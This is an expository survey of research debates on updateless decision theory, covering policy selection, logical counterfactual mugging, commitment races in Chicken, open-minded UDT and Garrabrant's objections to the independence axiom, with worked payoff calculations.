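The results for the logical coin and for Agent Simulates Predictor both depend on f. As an illustration, take Nesov's sums of $100 and $10,000. Let q be the probability that the early stage gives to the paying side. A policy of paying is then worth

10,000(1 − q) − 100q = 10,000 − 10,100q dollars.

At q = 0.5 this is $4,950. At q = 0.999 it is about −$90, and the break-even point is near q = 0.990. An agent that chooses its policy using a stage that has nearly worked out the coin will therefore refuse to pay, just as an agent that has updated would. If the stage is so early that it gives even odds to 2 + 2 = 4, the agent would agree to pay whenever 2 + 2 = 4, and the stage's beliefs about what Omega will do in return may be just as wrong.

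Demski later asked what should happen if the coin is whether a large number is prime, and how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should use before it chooses. The same calculation shows that a little more thinking can change the answer in either direction. Suppose the agent is asked to pay if a certain hundred-digit number is composite. About one number in 230 of that size is prime, so if the agent knows only this, q ≈ 0.996 and it values paying at about −$56. If it has also checked that the number isn't divisible by 2 or 3, q ≈ 0.987 and it values paying at about $32. If it chooses at a later stage, after finding that 7 divides the number, it will refuse again.

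Demski called policy selection "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. The policy has to be chosen after the inductor's beliefs have become sensible but before the critical information arrives, and nothing guarantees that such a moment exists. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he writes that each stage gives its own picture of how the agent's choice affects the outcome. There is no special reason to treat any one picture as correct, though some match human intuitions better.

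Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked in the comments whether a still earlier stage, f(f(n)), could decide how to use stage f(n). Martín Soto, who had by then worked with Demski on updatelessness, answered that extra layers protect better against learning harmful facts but rely more on the silly judgements of a very early stage. He thought no general solution was possible, because knowing exactly which information to use requires either having thought about it already or having been lucky with the prior. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. He warned that an AI that is too updateless may give up control to beings we don't think exist, while one that isn't updateless enough may miss chances to cooperate.

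It is also unclear whether the agent is reflectively stable. Demski thought the chosen policy would probably have no reason to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, since it could look up what the other would do and do that. But the agent can't keep thinking about which policy to follow, because its early stage has already fixed one.

### Knowing that a coin is hard

Policy selection recommends paying only if the early stage also believes that the predictor hasn't worked out the coin. A commenter on Demski's post *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) tested this with an agent that searches for short proofs. The predictor can search for medium-length proofs, but only a long proof settles the coin. If the coin falls on the rewarding side, the predictor pays the reward if it can prove "if the coin is on the paying side, the agent pays".

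The agent pays, but for a poor reason. It can prove what it gains by paying, but not what happens if it refuses, because it cannot rule out a medium-length proof that the coin is on the rewarding side. The commenter argued that an agent too weak to compute the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard to compute. If such a proof exists, the statement "If the coin is on the paying side, the agent pays" has a false first half, so it is true of every agent, and the predictor would reward them all, even those that would refuse to pay.

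Demski replied that a logical inductor doesn't need a proof that a coin is hard to work out. It can guess this from experience or from the assumptions behind cryptography. If it can't, it is right to assign some probability to the predictor having worked out the coin. The commenter accepted that this might work and suggested spending a small, fixed time on choosing a successor program, which brought the discussion back to how much time is enough.

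### Gains that the agent receives and gains that it doesn't

The post distinguishes two kinds of updateless reasoning. In Agent Simulates Predictor, being updateless leaves the agent better off in the situation it is actually in, because it finds a full box. Demski calls such cases "all-upside". In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays gets nothing back. The benefit goes to a possible self who saw the coin land the other way, and the paying agent no longer believes in that self. Demski calls these cases "mixed-upside", and whether the bargain is a good one depends entirely on the prior.

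This matters for the choice of f because an error in the early beliefs does less harm if one policy is better no matter how the probabilities shift. Demski hoped that one mechanism might handle all-upside cases with strong guarantees, while something messier, such as policy selection, dealt with the rest. He did not know how to fit the first mechanism to logical induction.

One commenter objected that reflective stability forces an agent to be updateless in both kinds of case. Demski did not dispute this, but he thought reflective stability and logical uncertainty might be incompatible. The right agent might have to achieve stability some other way, or do without it.

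Another commenter suggested replacing the agent's own earlier ignorance of mathematics with its uncertainty about how Omega picked the question. Suppose Omega offers a reward if the second prime number is 4. Demski objected at first that an agent shouldn't pay for the sake of a wildly unlikely world just because Omega takes it seriously. The two came to agree that it matters how Omega chooses its questions. If Omega searches for complicated false statements to use in muggings, the agent should refuse, even if it can't tell at first that they are false. According to a further comment, paying could make sense if Omega's method is as likely to pick true statements as false ones.

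### Could pi have been different?

A discussion with Demski in 2018 raised a more basic doubt. Omega is supposed to consider what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different, but it is unclear what that means for a logical inductor. The inductor's traders include every efficient program. Some compute pi by well-known methods, some by methods nobody has discovered, and some in encrypted form or with checks for tampering. To deceive them all, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics. If it alters only the obvious calculations, its verdict depends on how the agent computes pi, so two agents that would behave identically in reality could get different rewards.

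The same discussion produced an argument for learning more before choosing a policy. Suppose a first bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. If the second bit is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid $1 had that bit been 0. An agent that always agrees to pay earns 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. An agent that looks at the first bit can choose to agree only when that bit is 1. It then earns an average of 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 when the first bit is 1 and nothing when it is 0, for an overall average of $0.625.

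Looking at the first bit helps only if Omega keeps that bit fixed when it considers how the second might have come out. If the first bit can change too, the agent does better to choose before looking. More generally, an agent should learn everything the predictor holds fixed, and then choose a policy for what remains. The proof uses ordinary probability theory, so it doesn't strictly cover logical inductors. On this view, the right stage for choosing a policy depends on the predictor as well as the agent.

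The doubt about altered mathematics does not affect every logical mugging. One commenter described a version in which nobody can compute the digit at first. Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd, and promises to pay the agent $10 with probability p if it is even. Later, everyone can compute the digit. Omega never has to imagine a false digit. An agent that predictably pays earns $4.50 on average if the digit was equally likely to be odd or even.

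### Observations that no policy covers

Diffractor's 2024 posts explain more precisely why an agent can't be updateless about everything. Some observations, such as a card or a coin, are "plannable", meaning the agent could write down its response to them in advance. But to choose between plans, the agent needs estimates that it gets by thinking, such as each plan's expected utility. These estimates affect what it does, but the plan includes no response to them, so they are "unplanned". The agent could add them to the plan, but it would then need further estimates to compare the larger plans, and those would be unplanned too.

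*UDT1.01* makes a related criticism of standard UDT. To compare whole policies, the agent needs to know how the world responds to each of them, which is an enormous amount of information. Standard UDT puts this information into the prior without explaining where it came from. No method of learning can do well in every possible world, because for any policy there is a world that rewards only that policy and punishes all others. Diffractor concludes that progress requires assumptions about which worlds the agent might be in.

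Waiting to decide has the advantage that a later choice can depend on more information. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* (2024) sketches an argument that, under certain assumptions, logical inductors come to prefer thinking longer before they act. The most doubtful assumption is that committing to an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that action. This assumption fails against a weak opponent that can see a commitment but can't predict the later self's choice, as in Agent Simulates Predictor.

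Diffractor proposes using different beliefs for different effects of the same action. For ordinary effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs. For effects on its own past, as when someone helped it because they predicted what it would do, it uses the beliefs of the past self that was affected. For effects on alternative outcomes, as in counterfactual mugging, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that did not yet know which outcome would occur, because an earlier self would have preferred to learn more before committing, and a later one would already know the result and have no reason to care about the alternative. The resulting commitments are soft constraints, so the agent can break one if the ordinary effects turn out to matter far more than its past self expected.

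The past self must also be able to answer questions it never considered. Diffractor proposes letting it think for a time proportional to the length of the question. The phrase "the trillionth digit of pi" is too short to give the agent time to compute the digit, so it still pays. If Omega asks whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can see the answer almost at once and refuses. This separates hard coins from easy ones, but the dividing line depends on the wording. If Omega spent months naming a position in pi as "1 + 1 + 1 + …", the agent would have time to compute the digit and would refuse to pay.

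Diffractor could not get a logical inductor to work inside the resulting algorithm. Early beliefs about extremely long sentences are unavoidably unreliable, and traders can assign large effects to an action while risking very little money. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the sequence's index lists only five.

### Being wrong about mathematics forever

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) questions whether early beliefs should choose the policy at all. Its author, who describes himself as something of an outsider to UDT, spent a week talking to its proponents and found that they disagreed about how far back an agent's commitments should go. The strongest view is that they should go back to before the agent existed, because others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to build it. At that point the agent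 knows nothing about the universe. Extending this to mathematics is worse, because after a single early mistake an agent "may follow a stupid strategy forever".

Learning normally protects an agent from a bad prior, and updatelessness weakens that protection. The post leaves open that someone might construct a prior under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is smart, but doesn't provide one. Its alternative is Son of EDT, in which the agent would use evidential decision theory (EDT) and everything it currently knows to choose a policy for the future. EDT ranks actions by the expected utility conditional on taking them. The agent should do well on Newcomb-like problems it foresees, and it can do a good deal of mathematics before committing.

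If the agent can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, though, it may still commit while it knows almost nothing. Son of EDT also has the faults that Garrabrant found in every Son of X. An agent that starts with EDT would not keep using it, and might rewrite itself repeatedly into something hard to understand. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski treats a theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. The case for Son of EDT is that there may be no single clean theory to find. If so, researchers would have to analyse Son of EDT's behaviour one problem at a time.

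One commenter on the post proposed treating the earlier and later selves as separate agents, possibly with different preferences. The later self would decide which of its more ignorant predecessors to listen to, and on which matters. According to the post, Garrabrant similarly compares the relation between an agent's past and current selves to the problem of aligning an AI with people. The commenter had no formal version he liked.

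## The costs of committing early

An agent that lets its early beliefs choose its policy hands control to a later self that knows more. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant treats this as an instance of robust delegation, in which a limited agent starts out in control of a more powerful agent by designing it, but may not keep that control. The limited agent is usually a person and the powerful one an AI, but here they are the same agent at two different times.

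Delegating to later selves is easy in problems about coins and cards. In the simple models where updatelessness has a clear definition, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start, so it never gets smarter. Its later selves just look up their actions in the policy it chose. An agent that also learns mathematics has to choose a complicated program instead, and that program becomes a more powerful agent that the early self does not understand.

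Garrabrant concludes that such an agent can be reflectively stable only if a single "center of control" guides it at all times. This center must be simple enough for the early self to follow, and the later self must keep following it and use its much greater abilities to serve it. If the early self sets up the center wrongly, a very capable agent will work to carry out the mistake.

### The race to decide first

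Early commitment becomes more dangerous when several agents do it, a problem Wei Dai raised in reply to Garrabrant's account of Son of X. If several AI builders use a scheme like UDT2, each has a reason to give its system's first stage less time than would otherwise be best. A system that commits sooner may get the others to take its commitment as given, and it avoids learning about theirs. Dai wanted to avoid this arms race but did not know how. Garrabrant replied that he planned to make the amount of computation an adjustable parameter, but builders in an arms race would have a reason to set it low.

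The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both swerve they get 0, and if they crash each loses 10. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve and lose 1 or crash and lose 10. If both do it at once, they crash. A situation in which each side is under pressure to commit before the other does, and so before thinking properly, is known as a commitment race.

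In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski argues that UDT makes the race to commit first worse. A UDT agent has an advantage over agents that update, because it can commit to going straight in a game of Chicken and they have to respond to that. It always wants the option of moving first, since an early decision can be a decision to wait. But when two UDT agents meet, both want to move first. Each tries to work out how the other will react to its policy, without relying on what it learns about the other. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The agents also have less time, and their problem is harder because a whole policy is more complicated than a single action.

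Commenters on the post disagreed about whether thinking more can hurt an agent. One suggested that if a clever opponent turns itself into a driver who never swerves, the agent can crash into it on purpose, and an opponent that foresees this won't try. Another pointed out that a person facing an agent powerful enough to simulate them should go straight, because the agent will find this out and swerve. The first commenter conceded that the proposed agent would swerve. To keep going straight, it would have to prove that its opponent won't swerve and still not treat that as settled, which would require logical updatelessness.

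Demski's deeper point is about how agents come to expect the same outcome. Chicken has two stable outcomes in which exactly one driver yields, and the drivers need to know which driver that will be. Most accounts of how players form this shared expectation rely on learning from repeated play, real or imagined, but a UDT agent chooses its policy without looking at that experience. Demski compares this to people trying to coordinate by writing down their decisions at the same time, without seeing each other's. Learning doesn't guarantee a good result either, since repeated games have many stable outcomes and some are very bad for everyone.

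Some moral theories ask people to choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. UDT does something similar for the possible selves of a single agent, which works because those selves share a prior. Separate agents are not guaranteed to share one. In practice, people's beliefs roughly agree because they have lived in the same world and learned a lot about it. An agent that sets aside what it has learned also loses its reason to expect that the others started from the same beliefs.

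Demski tentatively suggested that agents should learn to be updateless. A designer would specify how a learning agent should eventually behave on the problems that UDT gets right, instead of starting with a fixed prior. If each agent's veil reflected what it had learned about the real possibilities, the veils would be more likely to match, but he did not know whether this would help agents coordinate. He still thought agents should be updateless about ordinary observations. Being updateless about mathematics no longer seemed to him to make sense, but he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

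### Learning a fact and letting it affect one's actions

In 2024 Soto described the difficulty as a trade-off that no decision theory can fully escape. An agent that learns the trillionth digit of pi may find many uses for it, including some it could not have foreseen. But if it lets the digit affect its actions, it stops cooperating with the version of itself that would have found a different digit, and so loses the benefits of agreeing to a mugging. An agent that knew exactly where the digit would matter could get both benefits by planning to use the digit on a quiz show and to ignore it when Omega asks for money, but agents rarely know this in advance.

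In a game like Chicken, an agent can lose its advantage just by thinking. If it responds to even a rough guess about what the other driver will do, the other driver can exploit that response. An agent that notices this may decide to commit at once, based on whatever vague beliefs it has. It can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

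Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected that this was not updatelessness as he understood it. He argued that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted, so information can't turn it against its past self or its other possible selves. In his view, a rational agent should want to avoid information only if some perverse agent punishes it for learning something, and that perverse agent would itself lose by doing so.

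Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said he had exaggerated in describing them as scared of information. They have to decide whether their actions should depend on that information. More dependence helps an agent respond well to what others do, but sometimes lets others exploit the agent. No rule settles this for every prior, and the agent has to decide before it has the information. Two agents with different priors may therefore choose policies that clash, even though neither has refused to learn anything. Yudkowsky's point shows that an agent need not avoid information, but it doesn't ensure that different agents share a prior.

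Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve this. Improving at Go makes it easier to beat a person but not a copy of oneself. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. He thought that agents that update might last longer, because an agent that commits early bets so heavily on its prior that it risks losing everything. But agents that update might lose most of their resources to agents that commit first.

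### Revising the prior when new possibilities appear

A less drastic approach is to let an agent correct its prior without updating on everything it sees. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) develops this approach for agents that have failed to think of some possibility. When the agent discovers the possibility, it asks what prior it should have started with had it known of it. It then follows whichever policy looks best under the corrected prior and is consistent with its past actions. A "closed-minded" agent would keep to its original policy.

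The post illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which the other driver moves first, after predicting perfectly how the agent will respond. Using the payoffs above, an agent that always goes straight makes a normal opponent swerve, and so gains 1. Now suppose the agent sees its opponent go straight and realises for the first time that some drivers never swerve. Let p be the probability it should have given to such a stubborn driver. Always going straight is then worth

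(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p.

A policy of swerving whenever the other driver goes straight is worth −1, because a normal opponent will take advantage of it. This policy is therefore better if p is above 2/11, or about 18%.

The prior can change here, but the agent still does not update on the opponent's move. If p is 10%, the agent keeps going straight even when the opponent has also gone straight. A normal opponent would have swerved, so a crash is now certain. An agent that updated would swerve whatever the value of p.

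If p is 30%, the agent swerves, so a normal opponent can exploit it by going straight just to make it think of stubborn drivers. The post shows that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy under its corrected prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. The post favors following the best policy, since an agent that had known about stubborn drivers from the beginning would also have swerved.

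The commenter who wrote the 2019 post on commitment races thought the race would start again, with agents competing to do strange things to change what others thought possible. A co-author of the proposal replied that this only gives others a reason to reveal things the agent would have wanted to consider anyway. That reply makes the agent's choice easier to defend, but it doesn't stop the competition. The proposal also leaves logical uncertainty for later work, so it offers no prior for digits of pi.

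### Paying for the same coin every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an Omega that comes back every week to ask for another $100, always on the basis of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have given up its $100. Under the original prior, the bargain is as good in the hundredth week as in the first, so a UDT agent keeps paying forever. Demski expects that many people would eventually start to feel foolish, especially if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

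His argument for eventually stopping is that an agent has to learn what situation it is in. Textbook problems give the agent the right prior, but a real agent would need a broad one that includes many strange worlds. Suppose the prior assigns a 50% chance to a world ruled by lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updating agent would. A UDT agent on Earth may refuse Omega to earn the lizards' reward, however much evidence it has that the lizards don't exist.

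Demski proposes a condition called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent applies UDT using the beliefs it had at an earlier time f(t), which may lag far behind t but must grow without limit. Suppose that in week t the agent uses its beliefs from week √t, rounded down. If it learns the result of the toss in week 5, it keeps paying through week 24 and stops in week 25. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent can go on paying, because the beliefs it uses to choose never include the latest result.

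The 2023 proposal would not produce this result by itself, because the agent's list of possibilities always included both sides of the coin. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of its authors said that the original idea allowed the agent to revise its prior only if it discovered a new possibility or changed its mind about how priors should be set. Under Eventual Learning, every fact eventually enters the prior, and only the agent's recent observations remain outside it.

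An agent with lagging beliefs is not dynamically consistent, meaning that it does not always carry out the plans it has made. In week 5, its beliefs still favour paying forever, but it will stop in week 25, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself so that it never stops. Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection and add that UDT gives up money in one situation only when it has a good reason elsewhere. Demski replies that a reason that comes from the prior is only as good as the prior. He also knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged, and he suspected that an agent with a broad prior would rewrite itself out of ignorance. In 2025 Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport sketched some basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT.

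Demski's best argument for revising the prior concerns an AI that we want to act on our own beliefs. Suppose we know exactly what people value and have narrowed down the human prior to two candidates. We can't tell which is right, but the AI will be able to. If it always gave them even odds, it might cause a catastrophe by the standards of the correct one. We would want it to learn which prior is correct and use it. Demski thinks we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse. This argument supports updating on evidence about which prior is right, but it doesn't show how soon an agent should update on a coin toss.

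Demski also considers a bargain between the agent's possible selves. Suppose each self starts with $500, Omega will come five times, and the agent maximises the product of the two selves' final wealth, as in a standard solution to bargaining problems.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth if the coin favours it | Wealth if it has to pay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
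| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas an agent that maximised average wealth would pay all five times and leave one of its possible selves with nothing. Demski admits that the analysis is rough. The self that has to pay gets nothing in return, so it would agree only as part of some larger bargain, which he does not describe.

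A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* preferred a simpler rule, under which an agent keeps a prior about the physical world but learns freely about mathematics. Someone had suggested a similar rule to Soto because it never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly. That person was willing to accept that the agent would lose out by refusing muggings based on digits of pi. Soto replied that the line between the two kinds of knowledge may not be sharp, and that other agents might still try to gain by committing before doing the mathematics.

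### Garrabrant on the worlds that did not happen

Garrabrant says little directly about the harm a bad early commitment might do. His closest remark is about a difficulty for the theory. He writes that he chooses reflective stability even though giving up updating makes things "very messy and confusing", particularly for mathematics.

Garrabrant uses "updateless" more broadly than "UDT", which he treats as one specific proposal. He calls an agent updateless if, after making an observation, it still cares about the possible worlds where the observation came out differently. In a 2022 comment, he called the idea of expected utility maximisation a mistake, because every argument he knew for it assumed that agents stop caring about those worlds.

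Garrabrant argues against the independence axiom, which requires that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is. His counterexample is a married couple choosing where to live. One wants Atlanta and the other wants Boston. If those were the only options, they would choose Boston, because the second preference is stronger. But there is an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would be wonderful for the partner who prefers Boston. They agree to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come, because that is fairer overall.

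The offer falls through, and someone invites the couple to pay a penny to switch to Boston. A couple that had stopped caring about California would go back on their plan and pay. This couple refuses, so nobody can take their money this way. Garrabrant adds that they could do the same even if they first thought about Atlanta and Boston after losing the offer, by following the plan they would have made. Like the open-minded agent, they can act as if they had committed early without having done so.

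*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), by a writer who goes by Ihor, connects this with a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that agents must obey the axiom if they always carry out their plans and, at each point, consider only what can still happen. Ihor argues that the first condition is enough to protect an agent from exploitation, so the agent can drop the second. Philosophers call this approach resolute choice. Dai commented that UDT had partly grown out of his doubts about the axiom in 2009. He said he had kept expected utility for mathematical uncertainty only as a placeholder, and as far as he knew nobody had replaced it.

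Another commenter objected that a UDT agent still obeys the axiom when it chooses between whole policies. Garrabrant accepts that UDT in its usual form maximises expected utility over policies, but he sees no good argument that an updateless agent must do so. The couple in his example have preferences between whole plans that break the axiom.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, raised a more serious difficulty for resolute choice. When the time comes to carry out a plan that will leave it worse off, the agent must either act against its preferences, which seems irrational, or change them, which doesn't defend the preferences it started with. Ihor answered that the agent's preferences were always about the plan as a whole and never changed. This answer works for the couple, who still think an 80% chance of California was a fair estimate, but it helps less when an agent has since learned enough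 mathematics to see that the beliefs behind its plan were foolish.
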